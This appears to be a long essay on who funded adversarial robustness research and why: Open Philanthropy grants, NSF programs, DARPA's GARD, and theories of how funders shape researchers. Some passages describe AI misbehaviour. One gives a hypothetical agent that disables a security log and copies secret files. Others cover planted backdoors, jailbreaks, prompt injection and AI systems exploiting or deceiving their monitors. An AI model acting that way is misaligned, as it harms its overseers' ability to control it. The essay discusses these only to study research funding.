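Catherine Olsson, who later investigated many of the robustness grants for Open Philanthropy, published *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* in March 2019. In that post, Olsson distinguished two reasons to care about adversarial examples, that they are a real-world threat and that they are an unsolved research problem. Olsson thought that machine learning experts usually knew the difference but that journalists and policy people often missed it.

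An attack is a real-world threat only if someone would use it. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cut the sign down, which is easier than computing a pattern of stickers. Making a classifier ignore changes too small for people to see is a research problem even without a likely attacker, because the task is simple to state and nobody can yet do it. People ignore such changes without effort, so a network that fails to do so has not learned what its developers intended.

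Most of the attacks failed in tests on commercial cars. This was good evidence against a threat to those cars, but it was not evidence that anyone had solved the research problem. A funder with Olsson's view could therefore accept the result and keep paying for the research.

However, an unsolved problem isn't necessarily important. Olsson did not try to say which lines of work on adversarial examples would lead to valuable insights and which were dead ends. A funder still has to judge that, and can't do so from the four premises alone.

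Security researchers made similar distinctions. In his slides *Attacks That Matter*, Carlini (2021) told colleagues that they had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should move on to realistic threat models and real systems, such as malware detectors, ad blockers and filters for harmful content. He cared whether researchers learned something new from a defense, not whether it was robust. DARPA could hardly have applied that standard in GARD, since it scored each defense by the accuracy it recovered.

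### Twelve grants with one purpose

Open Philanthropy listed "a number of grants" for adversarial robustness among its highlights of 2020, and it made more the following year. Some of the grant descriptions come from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021) dates Robin Jia's grant to August 2021. The funder said each of the following grants was for research on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

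| Researcher | University | Amount | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | 3 years | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
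| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | 3 years | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
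| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | not given | Open Philanthropy |

These twelve grants total $5,618,621. The three at Tübingen, in Germany, total slightly more than Mądry's grant at MIT. At least five went to researchers the funder described as early in their careers, which fits the aim of influencing a field through its younger members.

Open Philanthropy reported that Raghunathan's grant dates from August 2021 and that she received another $343,235, spread over three years, after moving to Carnegie Mellon. Chaowei Xiao received $200,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2022). Xie received his first grant in January 2021 and a second, for $114,000, two years later, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* (2023). The second grant was for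 the salaries and other costs of two graduate students.

These three grants, the Stanford gift, the $2,351 for technology costs and a later $45,000 project on language models total $6,423,207. The true figure is higher because Open Philanthropy also supported Shibani Santurkar's work on robustness. In December 2019 it also gave UC Berkeley $1,111,000 for Jacob Steinhardt to fund students working on robustness and several other subjects, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Even so, the funding was modest by government standards. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone.

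### What a grantee could learn from the wording

The repeated phrase is ambiguous about whose purpose it describes. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was supporting David Wagner's research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". This could mean that Wagner studied robustness in order to improve AI safety, or only that Open Philanthropy funded his work for that reason. A professor with no interest in advanced AI could therefore approve the sentence without saying anything untrue.

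"AI safety" is just as flexible, since DARPA had also presented deception as a safety problem.

In a separate sentence on each page, Open Philanthropy placed the grant within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. That sentence is the clearest evidence of the motive, but it describes how the funder classified its spending. The funder did not say there that the research itself was about those risks, or ask the researcher to study them.

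The wording of the grants varied slightly. Brendel's was for "robustness" rather than "adversarial robustness", and Jia's also covered out-of-distribution generalization, the ability to handle data unlike the training data. Both changes widened the subject beyond attackers. The descriptions of the later grants to Xiao, Xie and Raghunathan omitted "as a means to improve AI safety" but kept the sentence about advanced AI. Since the classification stayed the same, the omission is only weak evidence that the purpose changed.

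University staff reviewed at least eight of the twelve pages before publication, and Olsson was an investigator on all eight grants. Someone at each of those universities therefore had a chance to see both sentences, though that person may have been an administrator. A grantee who read the two short sentences would learn that the funder worried about advanced AI and thought robustness research could help, but not that the funder had misalignment in mind, how a result about image classifiers would reduce the danger, or which results would be most useful. The investigators may have explained this in conversation, but the public pages don't show whether they did.

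Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai, who received the $2,351, reviewed the page about their grant. That page was also more specific about the research. Open Philanthropy wanted them to study robustness to "unforeseen adversaries", attacks that a model's developers had not prepared for. GARD, by contrast, limited its tests to published attacks.

Open Philanthropy was much more open about its motive. When it gave $1.5 million to Percy Liang's group at Stanford in 2021, it said it hoped to build a pipeline of younger researchers who would work on alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. That October, it invited proposals on alignment, which it defined as creating systems more capable than their designers that "robustly try to do what their designers intended". Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years.

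In Open Philanthropy's draft of that call, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal explained the funder's motive to applicants. They expected researchers to do better work if they understood the pair's views on alignment risk, including the view that AI might do most productive labor later this century. They added that these views might not represent the whole organization. Beckstead was also one of the investigators on the grants to Xie and Brendel, but the pages for those grants don't mention these views or this motive.

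*Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, posted by Bergal, listed four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and truthful AI. Adversarial robustness was not among them. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) announced the resulting awards of $14,459,002 to 24 recipients, more than twice the total for robustness. Open Philanthropy thus funded robustness alongside its alignment program, and it explained itself much more fully to alignment applicants.

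The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also works on catastrophic risks, is a poor independent comparison for Open Philanthropy because the two sometimes acted together. According to Open Philanthropy, they split the cost of several postdoctoral fellowships equally. Open Philanthropy's 2022 class of AI fellows included Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley whose research program already included both robustness and alignment. He studied adversarial robustness in systems with several AI agents and ways to check whether a system had learned the right goal.

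### The 2025 call: safety before security

Open Philanthropy linked adversarial work to misalignment in its 2025 call, which had a budget of roughly $40 million over five months. Adversarial machine learning was the first of the call's five research clusters. In this work, a "blue team" tries to make an AI system follow safety rules very reliably, and a "red team" looks for cases where it breaks them. Open Philanthropy considered such contests necessary to ensure a low probability of catastrophic failure. It warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its two motivations: keeping near-human-level AI agents under control and finding safety methods that would still work for superhuman AI.

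In its guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy asked for "competent violations", in which a model breaks its developers' rules while effectively pursuing some goal. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file because it misread an instruction has failed through incompetence, and Open Philanthropy expected such failures to become rarer as models improved. An agent that switches off a security log and then copies secret files has committed a competent violation, and greater ability would make it more dangerous.

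A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is not pursuing a goal, so by this standard it has failed incompetently. That weakens the premise that more capable systems will inherit the weakness of image classifiers, because Open Philanthropy now expected many ordinary errors to disappear. It does not prove that the earlier grants were mistaken, since researchers had few capable agents to study when Open Philanthropy made them.

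In the guide, Open Philanthropy also distinguished "safety" violations, which occur when nobody is trying to cause them, from "security" violations, which an adversary can bring about. It was more interested in safety. It would still consider work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, because they show how well developers can instill rules in a model, but it preferred work on inputs that could set off bad behavior by accident. DARPA had made nearly the opposite choice for GARD, excluding general robustness to noise and funding defenses against deliberate attacks.

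IARPA and Open Philanthropy were interested in backdoors for different reasons. IARPA wanted to know whether someone had tampered with a model from an outside supplier. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to use backdoored models for challenge trials. In these trials, researchers deliberately build a model that misbehaves on certain inputs, then test whether the best safety methods can detect or fix the problem. If the methods fail on a planted fault, they may also fail on one that arises in training.

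Open Philanthropy called it valuable to tell clean models from trojaned ones or to reconstruct a trigger, as the TrojAI teams had tried to do, but gave these goals lower priority because they were difficult. It preferred methods that detect a dangerous input while the model is running.

By 2025 the funder had also lost confidence in adversarial training, at least for language models. It wrote that the method generalizes poorly to them and makes them less capable. Mądry, who received the funder's largest robustness grant, was best known for this method, and DARPA had singled it out as promising in 2019.

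One alternative, latent adversarial training, keeps the structure of Mądry's method but moves the attack inside the model. Call the first part of the network *h* and the rest *g*. The early layers turn an input *x* into a list of internal numbers, *h*(*x*), called activations. The attack then changes the activations instead of the input:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

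With this method, researchers look for an internal state that makes a model misbehave and train the model to behave well even in that state. They don't have to find the exact words that would cause the misbehavior. Open Philanthropy liked this method because searching all possible inputs may eventually become infeasible.

The size limit is a problem here too. If ε is too large, the search will find internal states that no realistic input could produce. If it is too small, the search may miss the states behind rare and extreme behavior, which could lie far from anything in the training data. The guide suggested replacing the ball of radius ε with an ellipsoid stretched along the directions in which real activations vary most. Open Philanthropy also gave $45,000 for a small project on the method, led by Stephen Casper, as described in its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Latent Adversarial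 Training Project*.

### Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 because it was increasingly working with several donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It still stated its purpose as strongly after the change. In a notice about hiring more grantmakers, Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote that if funding could prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI or biotechnology and did not, "we consider it our responsibility".

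Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the development of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its announcement *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The $6.4 million for robustness, spread over several years, is less than 2% of the 2025 figure, and the announcement does not mention adversarial robustness. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Another $70 million or more is for Redwood Research, which once tested adversarial training as a way to prevent catastrophic failures and now studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

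The funder has continued to support some of the same researchers, now for work on newer problems. In June 2025 Dawn Song's group received $3.39 million to build a test of how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025). That is about ten times her earlier robustness grant, which was for research on attacks against AI systems.

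According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, Tramèr, by then at ETH Zurich, received support for a project titled "Failure Modes in Superhuman Systems" from a $12 million fund that Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI to distribute. The project covers poisoned training data, checks on whether a model's answers are consistent, model theft, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Three of the four are standard problems in computer security.

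## The civilian science case: security grants and a joint safety program

NSF was funding research on adversarial examples, mostly through its cybersecurity budget, before DARPA announced GARD. In 2023 it added a program on the safety of AI systems, partly with Open Philanthropy's money, that excluded research on protecting those systems from adversaries. Researchers could therefore get NSF money for robustness as computer security or as dependable engineering, but through separate programs.

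### Robustness as cybersecurity

The older program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), covers topics from cryptography to cyberbullying. In its 2021 solicitation, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, NSF planned to spend $69 million a year on about 90 awards. It sought new ways to defend cyberspace against "determined adversaries" and told applicants to describe the threat model or specific risk their research would address.

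Machine learning was one of more than a dozen topics on which NSF invited proposals. Researchers could propose using it to detect attacks or studying its weaknesses, including "adversarial ML threats in model training, deployment, and reuse". NSF welcomed some work that DARPA had excluded from GARD, such as research on model inversion. But both agencies thought that fixing one weakness at a time was not enough, and NSF discouraged proposals that addressed a single vulnerability without advancing the science of security.

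NSF had funded such work for years by then. One award, for testing classifiers and hardening them against adversaries, ran from 2016 to 2019, according to the University of Virginia's *Automatic Techniques for Evaluating and Hardening Machine Learning Classifiers*.

MIT researchers explained their purpose more fully for an award that began in 2018. In their abstract, on the page *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* in CPS-VO's online archive of research projects, they asked whether machine learning would be reliable and "resistant to malicious tampering" in "safety-sensitive or even security-critical" uses. They called existing methods "catastrophically vulnerable" to worst-case inputs, meaning that the models failed badly, not that the failures could cause a global disaster. They planned to study the theoretical limits of robustness, the strengths and weaknesses of adversarial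 training, and ways to design classifiers with provable robustness. They would then test their models in public security challenges.

Ting Wang at Penn State received another award to build a defense that would work against any attack. Wang sought such a defense because "maliciously crafted samples" could have disastrous consequences in security-critical applications, according to Penn State's *Attack-Agnostic Defenses against Adversarial Inputs in Learning Systems*.

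NSF also funded a center for trustworthy machine learning led by Penn State. Its members included Dan Boneh, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, all of whom have also received Open Philanthropy money. Penn State lists three research directions: defending trained models against adversarial inputs, protecting training data from corruption, and addressing wider problems such as fake content and model theft. All three are security problems, but when Penn State announced the award, the center's leader, Patrick McDaniel, described its long-term vision as "safer machine learning."

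### A shared program under NSF's control

In early 2022, AI safety advocates organized responses to an NSF request for ideas, hoping the agency would make AI safety one of its funding topics for 2023. An NSF workshop the same year aimed to plan research on "provably safe and beneficial" AI. Its organizers compared making AI safe to making nuclear power safe, according to *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

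In February 2023, NSF published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a joint call with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures for proposals to a program of the same name (SLES). A learning-enabled system is any system with machine learning components, such as a self-driving car or a tool that helps doctors make diagnoses. NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in each of two fiscal years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, as it had with its own robustness grants.

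Foundation projects could last up to three years and receive up to $800,000. Synergy projects could last up to four years and receive between $800,001 and $1.5 million, but they had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF planned to make at most five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each of two deadlines. If it made all nine awards at the maximum amount, each round would cost $10 million.

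NSF ran the review and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read the reviewers' comments with the names removed, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. Researchers had to acknowledge the philanthropies' support in their publications, and NSF would share the projects' reports with the philanthropies. Open Philanthropy therefore had little say after the call for proposals was published, and its best chance to influence the research was the wording of the call.

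### What counted as safe

NSF argued that testing a model on a fixed set of examples gives little assurance about how it will behave in unprecedented conditions. It also doubted that anyone could verify a system for every possible input. It proposed that researchers test systems on data representing "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions and state precisely what they were guaranteeing.

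Each proposal needed four special sections, and NSF would return any proposal that lacked any of them. The last column of this table gives an invented example, a robot that carries hot drinks.

| Section | What applicants had to provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The parts of the system and the reasons for using them | A camera, a model that recognizes people and a learned controller |
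| Rationale | A precise safety goal in plain language and the reason it matters | The robot spills a drink on fewer than one trip in 1,000, because a spill could burn someone |
| Safety Plan | The conditions in which the system should be safe and a technique for checking that it is | Indoor trips with up to three people nearby, and a program that generates difficult ones |
| Validation | A plan to show that the technique works | 3,000 simulated trips, then trials with a real robot |

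Suppose the robot completes all 3,000 simulated trips without a spill. If its true spill rate on such trips is *p*, and the trips are independent of one another, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

For a spill rate of one in 1,000, that chance is about 5%, so the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. This conclusion applied only to trips like the ones their program generated, not to a trip that an attacker had set up.

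Such guarantees can also fail without an attacker. In *Science of Safe AI*, a report on a meeting of SLES researchers, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) warn that probabilistic guarantees depend on assumptions about a system's inputs that may not hold in practice, and that they may miss rare events.

Besides crashes and wrong predictions, the call's list of failures included unjustified confidence about unfamiliar data and "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is a floor that looks clean might achieve an unintended objective by learning to sweep dirt under the carpet. This kind of failure is close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment, and it resembles the "competent violations" that Open Philanthropy asked applicants to study in 2025.

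Two other requests would also have been familiar to people worried about advanced AI. NSF wanted systems to be resilient to "unknown unknowns", which would require better ways to notice unexpected dangers and strange behavior after deployment. It also thought researchers might sometimes need to inspect a model's internal logic to find behavior they could not discover through external testing.

NSF's examples of high-stakes uses included healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous systems, but it did not mention a global catastrophe. It also accepted work on general-purpose systems that could later be put to many uses, a description that fits large language models well. An applicant could read "unintended objectives" as a reference to floor-sweeping robots or to superhuman AI, and NSF did not say which it considered more important.

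The last exclusion in the SLES program description was "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA had done almost the opposite in GARD, excluding general robustness to noise. NSF gave no reason, but it may have wanted to avoid overlap with SaTC, whose annual budget for all of cybersecurity was nearly seven times that of SLES. Researchers could still get NSF money for the excluded work. According to CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, one award supports research on attacks against vehicles that use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

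The exclusion was awkward for Open Philanthropy, which had spent years funding adversarial robustness as a safety measure. FAR.AI had argued that a capable AI system might exploit its monitor's mistakes just as an attacker would. It was unclear whether such a system counted as an "adversary" under NSF's rule, so a cautious applicant might have avoided the subject.

### One program, two announcements

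In the first round, NSF made 11 awards, two more than planned, totaling $10.9 million. In its announcement, NSF said it aimed to make sure that advances in AI went "hand in hand with user safety", and it mentioned healthcare, commerce and transportation. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, presented safety as a condition for using AI more widely, calling it "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI".

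When the call came out, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had described it differently to alignment researchers. He told them that NSF was requesting proposals for empirical AI safety research after a year of negotiation. He thanked Open Philanthropy for its support, which he called essential, and highlighted the parts of the call about inspecting models and detecting anomalies.

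Hendrycks also told them that NSF had excluded research with high "capabilities externalities", research that makes AI more powerful as a side effect. People who fear advanced AI worry a great deal that such research could bring the danger closer. But NSF had not used the phrase, and its rule was narrower. It excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A new safety method that also made models more capable could still qualify.

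NSF's rule appealed to both engineers and alignment researchers. Engineers could take it to mean that a more accurate system is not necessarily safe, and alignment researchers could see it as a small safeguard against speeding up AI.

### What the two rounds funded

Most of the first 11 projects concerned machines that move or control physical equipment. A Princeton team would monitor robots and self-driving cars and intervene when necessary, while researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would work on power systems. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* defines safety as protection from accidental failures that could cause hazards such as collisions with pedestrians.

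The ban on security research did not rule out adversarial methods. A team at the University of Virginia, for example, proposed to use reinforcement learning to find rare but realistic driving scenarios in which a car's software fails, and then to improve the software. The team called these scenarios "adversarial", but the adversary was its own test program, and the purpose was to prevent accidents.

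Sharon Li and Jerry Zhu at the University of Wisconsin–Madison worked on recognizing data unlike a model's training data. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) illustrates the problem with footage of a Tesla nearly running into a train. In this example, a driving model labels the unfamiliar object a billboard with 95% confidence and predicts that it is safe to keep driving.

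Two of the first projects concerned generative AI. Harvard's, subtitled "Near and Long Term", was meant to provide theoretical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behavior. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois wanted to reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination and align AI with human values.

The second round, in 2024, also included many projects on robots and vehicles. *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* (Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche, 2025) described a Synergy project on robots that help older people live at home by setting the breakfast table or turning off the stove. Robots can learn such tasks by imitating people, but the researchers pointed out that this training does not teach them what is safe. Tianyi Zhang's project searches for traffic situations that lead to collisions,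 works out which part of a car's software is at fault and repairs it. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* lists raising public confidence in autonomous vehicles among the project's purposes.

Adams (2024) reported in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois received $800,000 to make large language models safer. They counted a model as unsafe if it gave false, inconsistent or harmful information, for example to a patient with a medical question. One of their three goals was "Alignment Safety", which meant matching a model's answers to the user's objectives and, above all, avoiding false or misleading statements. Open Philanthropy had used "alignment" to mean the problem of controlling systems more capable than their designers.

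Daniel Brown's project at the University of Utah came closer to Open Philanthropy's concern. Brown's talk at the 2025 meeting, *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025), presented the research under the heading "The Alignment Problem". An AI system that learns its goals from human feedback may learn them wrongly. Brown wanted to calculate limits on how badly it would then perform, devise tests of whether its goals match people's, and train it to act sensibly while its goals remain uncertain. Brown's list of grants gives the award as $439,425. In 2021, before NSF issued the SLES call, Brown published a paper on verifying the values of AI systems.

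Some grantees borrowed their stated purpose from NSF. The abstract in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, for a project led by Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and others, repeats whole sentences from the solicitation. In the sentence about the limits of fixed test sets, the only change is from "high-stakes" to "complex" operating environments. Because so much of the wording is NSF's, the abstract is weak evidence of why the applicants wanted to do the research.

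### Adversaries return

In February 2025 the SLES researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania with specialists in machine learning theory and language models. The organizers wanted "to broaden the scope of SLES", according to the meeting's agenda, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. Twenty-one SLES researchers gave short talks, and one of four working groups discussed attacks and defenses. One poster was about jailbreaking robots controlled by language models. Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke about the impossibility of strong watermarking, which would hide a lasting mark in AI-generated content so that others can identify it.

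In their report on the meeting, Alur and colleagues sorted the participants' definitions of safety into three groups. The first concerns the state of a system, such as whether a drone stays clear of the ceiling. The second concerns adversaries, even though the participants came from a program that had excluded protection against them. The third concerns people, who may reasonably distrust a system that cannot explain its behavior or limitations.

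Alur and colleagues also criticized much of the existing robustness work for its narrow, artificial threat models, which leave out rain, fog and physical alterations to a scene. They recommended more work on poisoned training data for robots and on attacks against AI agents. They thought the subject especially suitable for government-funded academic research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. GARD's program manager, Bruce Draper, had made a similar argument about commercial AI.

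NSF ran only the two planned rounds under the SLES call, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the program as archived. NSF still supports robustness research through other programs. SaTC's successor makes trust its central aim, according to NJIT's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*. NSF's *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks* describes a $180,000 award for a statistical theory of Mądry's method and justifies the work by citing errors in healthcare, scientific research and security. According to FindGrants, another recent award treats changes in data and deliberate attacks as two causes of the same problem, with attacks making the failures worse.

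### A wider field and a missing reason

The advocates who lobbied NSF in 2022 disagreed about whether its support would help. Some thought NSF grants would make AI safety more respectable and bring many capable people into the field. Others feared the grants would produce many papers that were labeled AI safety but didn't address its central concerns. One suggestion was to ask NSF to fund only a concrete subject, such as interpretability, so that research would be less likely to stray from those concerns.

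Neutral wording was useful at NSF because outside scientists review the proposals. A reviewer who considers human extinction from AI far-fetched might still support a project on detecting unfamiliar data. The program reached people outside the AI safety community. According to Alur and colleagues, most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. Researchers in these fields have long worked on proving that machines behave as intended.

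However, $20 million would probably have attracted many of the same people even if the call had openly stated the concern about catastrophe. NSF did not run a similar program with such a call, so there is no comparison that could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the money.

Alur and colleagues' account of the origins of SLES is stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy's reason got lost. They wrote that the need for safe autonomous systems in control and robotics "was the catalyst" for the program, and they named Open Philanthropy as a partner without mentioning its concern with advanced AI. They discussed "catastrophic failures" in a more ordinary sense, noting that a robot that spills water does more harm in the home of someone who needs assistance than in a laboratory. Their larger-scale example was a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice.

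In its call for proposals, NSF kept some of the failures that worried Open Philanthropy but did not explain why they might be especially dangerous. Applicants could choose the failures they already knew how to study, and most chose accidents. This was a good result if Open Philanthropy wanted to make AI systems more dependable in general. If it wanted researchers to work on misalignment, its $5 million paid for a few relevant projects, and Brown might well have sought funding for similar research anyway.

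The missing reason makes little difference for some research. The Future of Life Institute asked Li why AI existential safety mattered. Her answer, in the institute's *Sharon Li*, is that systems must handle unknown situations with caution because real data often differ from training data. Li and Zhu made the same argument with the Tesla and the train. A reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs would be useful for both purposes.

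Other methods may not carry over as easily. An engineer who builds a safety monitor for a self-driving car can assume that the car is not trying to deceive the monitor. Someone worried about misalignment would want to test that assumption first. NSF required applicants to state their assumptions about the environment but not about the system's own goals.

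## Two accounts of how a funder's purpose reaches researchers

Most SLES grantees could do their research without sharing Open Philanthropy's worry about catastrophe, or even knowing about it. Scholars disagree about how much a funder's purpose affects the researchers it pays. According to the enlistment account, researchers who answer a funder's calls come to see problems as the funder does. According to its main rival, the relabeling account, they carry on with work they would have done anyway and describe it in whatever terms the funder wants.

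### Enlistment

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that military funding of AI research is a form of enlistment. They began with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. Discarding everything that was not a PDF left 7,187 documents, issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

Widder and colleagues used three tools to decide what to read closely. A searchable database let them search by keyword and filter by date or agency. A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, often just the year, which revealed the programs that the department reissues regularly. They also built a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages into themes by which words tend to occur together, and chose 40 themes to keep the categories from being too broad or too narrow.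 They call their findings indicative and did not try to survey the whole collection, so they can show that defense agencies use a certain kind of language but not how often they use it.

They argue that a call influences applicants before anyone receives money. Applicants expect the department to favor proposals that serve its needs, so they have to think about which military problems their research might help solve, and this "enrolls them into thinking like the DOD". At the same time, the label "basic research" gives them "moral wiggle room", because they can regard the work as unconnected to any use in war.

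The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports university scientists, invited "blue sky" research and quoted the Defense Department's definition of basic research as study without specific applications in mind. But it also required the work to be "related to long-term national security needs" and listed training students for the defense workforce among its aims. An Army call for basic research at historically Black colleges was more specific, suggesting that laser-based remote sensing could help aim field artillery.

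A hypothetical professor wants to know why image classifiers rely on backgrounds. The professor applies to a defense program, proposing to study drone footage of vehicles and describing an enemy who might exploit the weakness. Two students then write their dissertations on that footage. By the time the laboratory applies for its next grant, it routinely studies the military version of the question, though nobody there decided to do military research.

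Widder and colleagues call the enlistment "mutual" because academics also influence the military. New techniques appeared in the department's calls shortly after they became popular in universities. In one social science program, the phrase "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm popular at the time. The department was slower to accept deep learning, the use of large neural networks. It criticized deep learning's "crippling fragility" in a 2018 call and barred applicants from using it in several calls. In later calls the department treated AI as inevitable, although it still acknowledged the same weaknesses.

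This change matters for robustness research because Widder and colleagues found a recurring argument that they call the "one small problem" caveat. The writer of a call praises a method, names a defect that keeps it from working in realistic conditions, and asks for research to fix that defect. A 2020 call on adversarial machine learning cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads but noted that tiny changes in operating conditions easily defeat deep learning. Widder and colleagues object that no self-driving car had yet moved beyond trials in narrowly defined places.

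Robustness is an obvious candidate for the one small problem. A researcher may see a defense against adversarial examples as purely protective, but it also removes a reason for the military not to use AI. GARD, which DARPA described as basic research, kept its teams away from military systems and data. Widder and colleagues do not discuss GARD, but their argument implies that this distance made researchers easier to enlist. A professor who would refuse to work on a weapon might be willing to make classifiers harder to fool.

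However, a call for proposals shows only what a funder hopes to get. Widder and colleagues did not ask grantees what they believed, and they acknowledge that a study of the contracts would deepen their research. They say they are less concerned with anyone's intentions than with how military obstacles become problems for AI researchers to solve. They infer how applicants think from what applicants have to write, but a professor can write two pages about national security without thinking about the subject again.

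The two parts of the argument also make it hard to test. Grantees who talk about defending the country appear to have adopted the department's purpose, and those who say they are only doing basic research appear to be using the wiggle room, so neither answer could count against the account. A better test is whether researchers change their views about which problems are important after they start applying for defense money.

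In the paper's acknowledgments, Gururaja discloses that military money partly supports his work, though not this project. He still helped write a sharp critique of military funding, which is slight evidence against a crude version of enlistment.

### Relabeling

A commenter on Catherine Olsson's post wondered whether researchers shared Olsson's view of tiny changes as an unsolved research problem, since many papers on the subject did not describe their purpose that way. The commenter suggested that researchers might have seen it as a research problem but presented it as a real-world one because they thought their papers would not be accepted otherwise.

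The commenter was guessing about papers, not grants, and admitted not knowing what researchers thought. But grant applicants have at least as strong a reason to choose words that suit the reader, because without the grant they may not be able to pay their students.

There is better evidence that scientists use labels flexibly. For *The Idea of 'Basic Research' in Language and Practice* (2004), Calvert interviewed British and American scientists and policy makers and identified six definitions of "basic research" in use. A later paper by Calvert drew on interviews with 49 researchers and policy makers, according to Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?*. Calvert concluded that people draw selectively on the term's many meanings "to protect their interests and their scientific ideals".

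If the same scientist can call a project "basic" to one audience and "useful" to another, the label in a grant application is poor evidence of what the scientist thinks. This flexibility also weakens part of the enlistment account. Widder and colleagues treat "basic research" as a phrase that lets the department draw academics in, but academics may also use it to take the department's money while limiting how far its priorities shape their work.

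An example from Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, fits both accounts. Widder and colleagues report that a debate in its computer science school distinguished weapons research from other military research. Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, counted as other military research because the university itself had not put weapons on it. This classification may have eased the consciences of people who had already joined a military project, or given them a convenient description for work they wanted to do anyway.

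Inconsistent labels are not necessarily dishonest. Hoffman argues in *Social Studies of Science* that research considered basic in one situation may be considered applied in another, which can make the distinction look like mere rhetoric. A method for finding a classifier's worst errors is both a contribution to theory and a tool for attackers, so a researcher can truthfully describe it to NSF as the first and to DARPA as the second.

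Scientists often change their research as well as their descriptions of it, which is a more serious problem for the relabeling account. For *The art of getting funded* (2006), Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them more dependent on outside money. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and for adapting their research. These adaptations affected the quality and originality of the research, and top scientists used different strategies from others.

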